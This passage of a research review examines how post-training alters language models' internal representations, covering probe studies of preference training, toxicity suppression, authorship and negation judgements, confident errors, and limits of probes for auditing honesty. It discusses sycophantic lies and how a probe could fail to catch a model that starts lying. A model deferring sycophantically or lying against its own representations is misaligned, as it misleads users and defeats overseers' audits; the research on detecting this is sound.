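Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That is a reasonable guess, but the increased sycophancy could instead cause the separation. Post-training might teach a model to defer to users as a separate behavior, which may then resemble stating a falsehood less closely. The two changes may also have a common cause. Testing this would require altering the relation between the two directions and measuring whether sycophancy changes.

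The behaviour that counts as a lie may also have changed, because the sycophancy examples depend on when a model switches its answer. A base model that repeats the user's answer might be continuing a text in which that answer has just appeared, while a chat model might be deferring to someone who claims a doctorate. If so, probing for lies is a somewhat different task in each kind of model.

### Preference training and the quality of an answer

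Preference training is meant to make a model favour better answers, so it might also make the difference between good and bad answers easier to read from the model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this for six training methods. DPO and ORPO both learn from pairs of answers. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. KTO learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. PPO is the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO is a newer one that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

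For each pair of answers, the researchers subtracted the final activation for the rejected answer, x_r, from the final activation for the preferred one, x_c. They trained a linear probe to tell x_c − x_r from x_r − x_c, which amounts to finding a direction w such that

w·x_c > w·x_r

Anything the two answers have in common cancels out. Each model and layer has its own newly trained probe, and the table shows the AUROC for the best layer.

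| Model after training with | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| DPO | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| ORPO | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
| SimPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| PPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| KTO | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. KTO made them easier to read in all three. Sinha and colleagues conclude that methods with similar aims can have very different effects inside a model.

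The study's numbers are hard to interpret. The starting models were public checkpoints that had already been through post-training, so the results show the effect of adding a little more preference training. The researchers also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. SimPO and PPO changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, but that may be only because the training was too light to have much effect.

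ORPO, however, damaged two of the models. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, Llama's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that used for DPO, SimPO and KTO. Any training that damages a model this badly might also make its representations of better and worse answers harder to tell apart, so the ORPO results are weak evidence about the method itself.

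The improvement under KTO may come from the probe's examples rather than from the model. Sinha and colleagues took these examples from the version of the dataset that each method uses, and KTO's version contains separate answers instead of matched pairs, which may make good and bad answers easier to tell apart. Running the untrained model on KTO's examples would settle this. The paper attributes KTO's advantage to its heavier penalty for undesirable answers, but its listed settings weight desirable and undesirable answers equally.

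The comparison between DPO and SimPO is the cleanest because both used the same dataset version, learning rate and number of examples per update, and neither damaged the models. SimPO left the AUROC unchanged, while DPO lowered it by 0.03 in both Llama and Qwen. This is a small effect from one study of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but it is the best evidence in the table that the training method matters.

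Sinha and colleagues use crosscoders to explain these differences. They report that DPO rotates features that the original and trained models share, while ORPO weakens them. By their own standard, a crosscoder has to account for at least 75% of the variance in both models, but four of the six for Llama did not. Those for PPO and SimPO were only slightly below the threshold, while those for KTO and ORPO accounted for just 71% and 69% of the original model's variance. The explanation for DPO is also incomplete, because rotation alone wouldn't make a newly trained probe less accurate. The preferred and rejected answers must also have moved closer together relative to their spread.

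The study trained a new probe for each model, so it doesn't show whether the directions for preference survived. After KTO, the best layer for Llama moved from 11 to 24, so the new probe may be detecting something quite different from the old one. Testing the original model's probe on each trained model, at the same layer and on the same answers, would show whether KTO made preferences easier to read along an existing direction or led the model to represent them along a new one.

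## Does post-training change what is represented, or how the answer uses it?

Researchers can study this question fairly cleanly with toxic language, because they can find individual weights that promote toxic words and compare them before and after training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) does this for DPO training of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019.

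They first trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's last layer, and it was 94% accurate on held-out comments. Then they looked for weights that write in the same direction. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

The vector kᵢ determines when neuron i is active, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values just below zero. Some of the vectors vᵢ pointed in a similar direction to the probe, and the words they made more likely were mostly insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors during a run lowered the average toxicity score of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

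DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, without removing these vectors. All the model's weights, including the toxic ones, were almost identical before and after (cosine similarities above 0.99). But the toxic neurons were less active, because DPO had shifted the activations that reach them. In an invented example, a neuron has k = (1, 0) and receives the activation x = (0.5, 1), so k·x = 0.5 and the neuron is active. If training moves x to (−0.3, 1), then k·x = −0.3 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although k and v are unchanged.

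The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative activation m, such as −0.1, so a small change to its output vector v pushes the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and spread out because DPO discourages departures from the original model.

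This is good evidence that preference training can suppress a behaviour while leaving the components behind it intact, but the case may not be typical. GPT-2 itself generated the toxic training examples while steered with the same probe used to find the toxic vectors, so the training targeted the probe's direction more precisely than ordinary preference training would. The study also examined how the model produces toxic words, not whether it recognises them in a prompt.

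### A wrong threshold or a wrong order?

Laubrock compared what probes can read from a model with what the model answers, before and after post-training. He needed a measure that works for both and isn't affected by a model's preference for one answer, so he took one from signal detection theory. Psychologists use this theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from which answer they favour.

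His main test case is whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The model's score for a text is

s = log P("AI") − log P("human")

and its *sensitivity* is

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the scores for the two kinds of text are normally distributed with the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. (This is the conversion that turned an AUROC of 0.74 into 0.91 standard deviations for sycophantic lies.) A d′ of 0 is chance. A negative d′ means that the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

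The *criterion* measures bias:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of AI texts that the model labels "AI", and F is the share of human texts it labels "AI". A positive c means the model is biased towards answering "human".

Suppose one model gives every human text a score of −3 and every AI text −2, while another gives human texts −2 and AI texts −3. Negative scores mean "human", so both models call every text human, are right half of the time and have the same criterion. Adding 2.5 to every score makes the first model right about every text, because only its threshold was in the wrong place. The same change makes the second model wrong about every text, because it scores human texts above AI texts, and moving the threshold can't change that order.

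### Who wrote the text?

Laubrock tested six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The German test texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. The table gives d′ for a classifier that uses only word frequencies, for linear probes two thirds of the way through the network, and for the models' own answers to the same plain prompt, averaged over the six models.

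| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes (median) | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | close to the maximum of 3.14 | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | close to the maximum of 3.73 | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would take a model from chance, an AUROC of 0.5, to about 0.4.

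The results varied a lot around the average. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus, but it fell under all three of Laubrock's wordings of the question in only 8. The underlying scores ordered the texts less well, but this would be hard to notice in a conversation because in most conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

The probes are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. A word count, which uses no language model, did at least as well, so the probes add nothing by the standard of Garg's floors. In the Gemma and Qwen models, probes trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, because features that mark AI text in one genre mark human text in the other. The activations contain the cues, but the probe learned from its labels which cues indicate AI text, much as a latitude probe can learn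 from its labels where each country is. The language model may never have had that information. Putting sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most of the models, which fits this explanation, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

### Statements with "not"

Laubrock can't share the German texts because some are private or under copyright, so nobody else can repeat this part of his recent, single-author preprint. He therefore ran the same analyses on public data, Marks and Tegmark's negated city statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." On these statements, post-training had the opposite effect. The table gives d′, which can be at most 4.54.

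| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answer, base | Answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Four base models answered badly, and post-training largely or completely fixed this. The two Gemma base models put only 18 to 32% of their probability on "True" and "False", so their scores are less reliable. The probes were already perfect in every base model. Laubrock concludes that the base models already represented the truth of these statements and that post-training changed how the models use that representation to answer.

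The probe results don't establish the first half of that. He trained these probes only on negated statements, which are true exactly when the city and country don't belong together. In Bürger and colleagues' notation, the polarity p is always −1, so τp is −τ. A probe can therefore classify every statement correctly by detecting whether a pair such as Bokaro and China belongs together, then reversing the sign, even in a model that ignores the word "not". Any comparison of base and post-trained models has to resolve this ambiguity, and perfect probe accuracy can't do so. A single probe trained on both plain and negated statements would be a much better test.

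Another of Laubrock's own measurements suggests that post-training changes what is represented. He trained a probe on plain city statements and tested it on negated ones. In the base models, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus), but after supervised fine-tuning it ranked them correctly (0.69 and 3.05). By the formula for such probes, |t_G|² − |t_P|², this means the general truth direction was weaker than the polarity-sensitive direction before fine-tuning and stronger after it. Du and colleagues couldn't have seen this change, since their probes used only affirmative statements. The result isn't conclusive, because the probe read the last position of the prompt, where the activation partly reflects the answer the model is about to give.

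Post-training mostly changed little on true and false statements about miscellaneous facts. OLMo 2's answers already had a d′ of 1.79 on these statements, compared with 2.15 for the probe, so better use of the activations could have improved the answers only a little.

### Where the change is

Exchanging layers and activations between checkpoints doesn't depend on a probe. If post-training had changed only a final stage that formats the answer, the upper layers would decide how well a stitched model does. For authorship, the lower layers mattered more. These are the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with 32 layers in total:

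| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The result for OLMo 2 was similar, although its change was spread over roughly the first 14 layers. Two of the Apertus scores lie outside the range of the models they came from, so combining the layers itself affects the scores. With only the first layer from the fine-tuned model, d′ even rose to 0.73. The experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning only adjusted the output stage, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

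Laubrock swapped activations between the checkpoints at selected positions to find where in the prompt the change lies. At layer 16, halfway through the network, swapping the activations at the words of the text made almost no difference. Swapping those after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints. With the base model's activations at these later positions, the fine-tuned Apertus model's score rose from −0.04 to 0.41, almost exactly the base model's own score.

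By layer 16, the later positions have already collected information from the text, so replacing their activations replaces that information too. The result therefore does not establish that post-training changed only how the model uses the text's representation. Earlier in the network, replacing the text's own activations transferred between about a quarter and two thirds of the difference in Apertus, depending on the layer, but none in OLMo 2.

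For negated statements, the pattern in the two models was reversed. Laubrock inserted the post-trained model's activations into the base model, only at the words of the statement, and measured how much of the repair this transferred. The highest share at any layer was 82% for OLMo 2, 45% for Gemma 3 12B, 23% for Apertus and 19% for Gemma 3 4B. So in OLMo 2, fine-tuning had changed what the model represented, and the base model's upper layers could mostly give the right answers from the new encoding of the statement. This also held when the statement came before the question, so the change in encoding can't have depended on seeing the question. In Apertus, most of the repair came from the positions after the statement, and inserting activations there transferred 96% of it at layer 10.

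Probe transfer between the base and final models is consistent with a mixed answer. Probes read at the words of the German texts lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average, though most were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have failed. At the last position (the answer position), probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Part of this loss came from a change of direction, which a new probe trained on the final model can follow. But post-training also made the information there harder to read in four of the six model families, where even new probes did worse on at least one corpus. For Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries, their d′ fell by 0.90.

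These results only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, and Laubrock says much the same. Post-training preserved most of what the models represented about the texts, but its changes began in early and middle layers and, at least in OLMo 2, affected how the model encoded the statement.

### What two thousand labels can do

To test whether training data can determine how a model uses its cues, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgements of German news texts. The added judgements differed only in their question or labels. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

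| Added judgements | Held-out news | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| An unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

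Correct labels had a large effect, which carried over to newspaper segments and textbook summaries by a different AI model. On the chat messages, the same labels made the answers worse than chance, though a probe could still separate those messages about as well as in the base model (1.32, compared with 1.42).

Laubrock's explanation is that the model learned to answer using cues from news writing, which are misleading in chats. To test this, he fitted a probe for AI-written news on the base model, before any of this training, and compared its score for each chat message with the trained model's answer. The correlation was 0.68, whereas it was close to zero for models trained with random labels or none. Classifiers based only on words or letter sequences in the news also predicted the answers, but less well (0.32 and 0.43). This is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning can connect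 an answer to something the base model already represents, because the probe couldn't have picked up anything from the later training.

The two thousand examples made up about 9% of this training set. By comparison, a search of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, or 0.3% of the total, and none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. These counts are consistent with fine-tuning repairing the truth judgement and weakening the AI-authorship judgement, but this is only a correlation. The run with no added judgements also did not reproduce the decline that the official fine-tuning caused, so the experiment doesn't explain that decline.

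### The markers between turns

Many of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found with their crosscoder are active mainly on the markers between turns, so they tested whether these positions matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activations, replaced those at the markers with the chat model's, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the top half of the crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific features at every position. Adding those features had closed half of the gap near the start of a response.

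Some of this gain may have little to do with chat behaviour. A base model hasn't learned what the markers mean, so its activations there are probably of little use to the chat model's later layers, and almost any sensible replacement would help. The experiment also covered only the middle layer of a small model. Laubrock's plain prompts contain no markers, yet the change between checkpoints was still mostly in the positions after the text. On the chat messages, more of the change was at the cue for the answer than at the question. Post-training seems to act where the prompt cues a response, whatever symbols are there.

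The timing is fairly consistent too. In OLMo 2, d′ on the textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. Laubrock compares this with Heidari and colleagues' 2026 study of evaluation awareness. He describes supervised fine-tuning there as amplifying the base model's existing representation of whether someone is evaluating it, which fits the cosines from that study.

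### Confident errors

Post-training also makes answers more extreme. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. For an ideal observer, the log-odds of "AI" should differ between these two prompts by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

for every text. In the base models they differed by 0.18 to 1.40, and in five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this is a change of scale, since the post-trained models' scores also varied far more from one text to the next.

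Extreme probabilities are most harmful when the answer is wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, and counted wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Each base model gave 38 to 104 such answers, and its instruction-tuned version gave 10 to 35 times as many (560 to 2,061).

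Huang and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned versions of three models with the base model's plain prompt. This control experiment suggests that the chat format matters at least as much as the change in the weights, although they attribute most of the effect to the weights.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
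| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |

They also decoded each layer's activations into words. The gap between the two most likely tokens stayed near zero through about the first 85% of the network, then grew to more than 4 logits. A gap of 4 logits makes the first token about 55 times as probable as the second. They conclude that overconfidence arises in the late layers. However, they looked only at answers with a final probability of at least 0.95, and the gap grew in the same way for correct answers. The late increase therefore accompanies confident answers in these models whether they are right or wrong, and it doesn't show what post-training changed.

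Longer training gives better evidence that preference training contributes to confident errors. Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors after one pass through its DPO data and 2,409 after eight. When Huang and colleagues capped how far training could push the preferred and rejected answers apart, the model made 1,591 after one pass, about the same as without the cap, but only 1,559 after eight.

The study's most relevant result for honesty is that linear probes on the intermediate layers found no sign that the model still held the correct answer when it gave a confident wrong one. About two thirds of these errors were stable, meaning the model kept giving the same wrong answer when asked again. Orgad and colleagues' probes also did poorly on errors of this kind. In such cases the model apparently has no correct representation to misread.

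### Reading honesty from the inside

A gap between a probe's output and a model's answer is poor evidence of dishonesty. Laubrock describes his models as representing one thing and saying another, and he thinks comparing probes with answers could be useful in auditing. But the models had no obvious reason to lie about who wrote a textbook summary, and the word-frequency classifier's outputs differed from their answers just as much as the probes' did. At least for authorship, the models' failure to learn which cues matter would explain the gap equally well.

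A model may also be unable to report something that a probe can read. According to Laubrock, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) identifies a small subspace of representations that a model can put into words, and post-training shapes what that subspace contains. If this holds up, a false answer would be much more suspicious when the truth is readable inside the subspace than when it is readable only outside it.

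The position of the probe also matters. After fine-tuning, Apertus judged every negated statement correctly, so the direction that separates true statements from false ones at the last position also separates the answer "True" from the answer "False". A probe fitted there can't distinguish the truth of a statement from the model's answer, and if the model started to lie, the probe might match the false answer. Du and colleagues' truth probes may have the same problem. Probes on the words of the statement are less prone to it, and they also survived post-training better. But information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations at a statement can't reflect a decision that depends on a later question. A probe there can show what the model took from the text, which an auditor would have to compare with the answer.

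An auditor who fits a probe to one checkpoint should retest it after further training, using the kind of text the probe will be applied to. This is particularly important if the probe reads the last position. Even a retested probe would miss the kind of confident hallucination that Huang and colleagues studied, because the activations don't seem to contain a correct answer that differs from the model's output.
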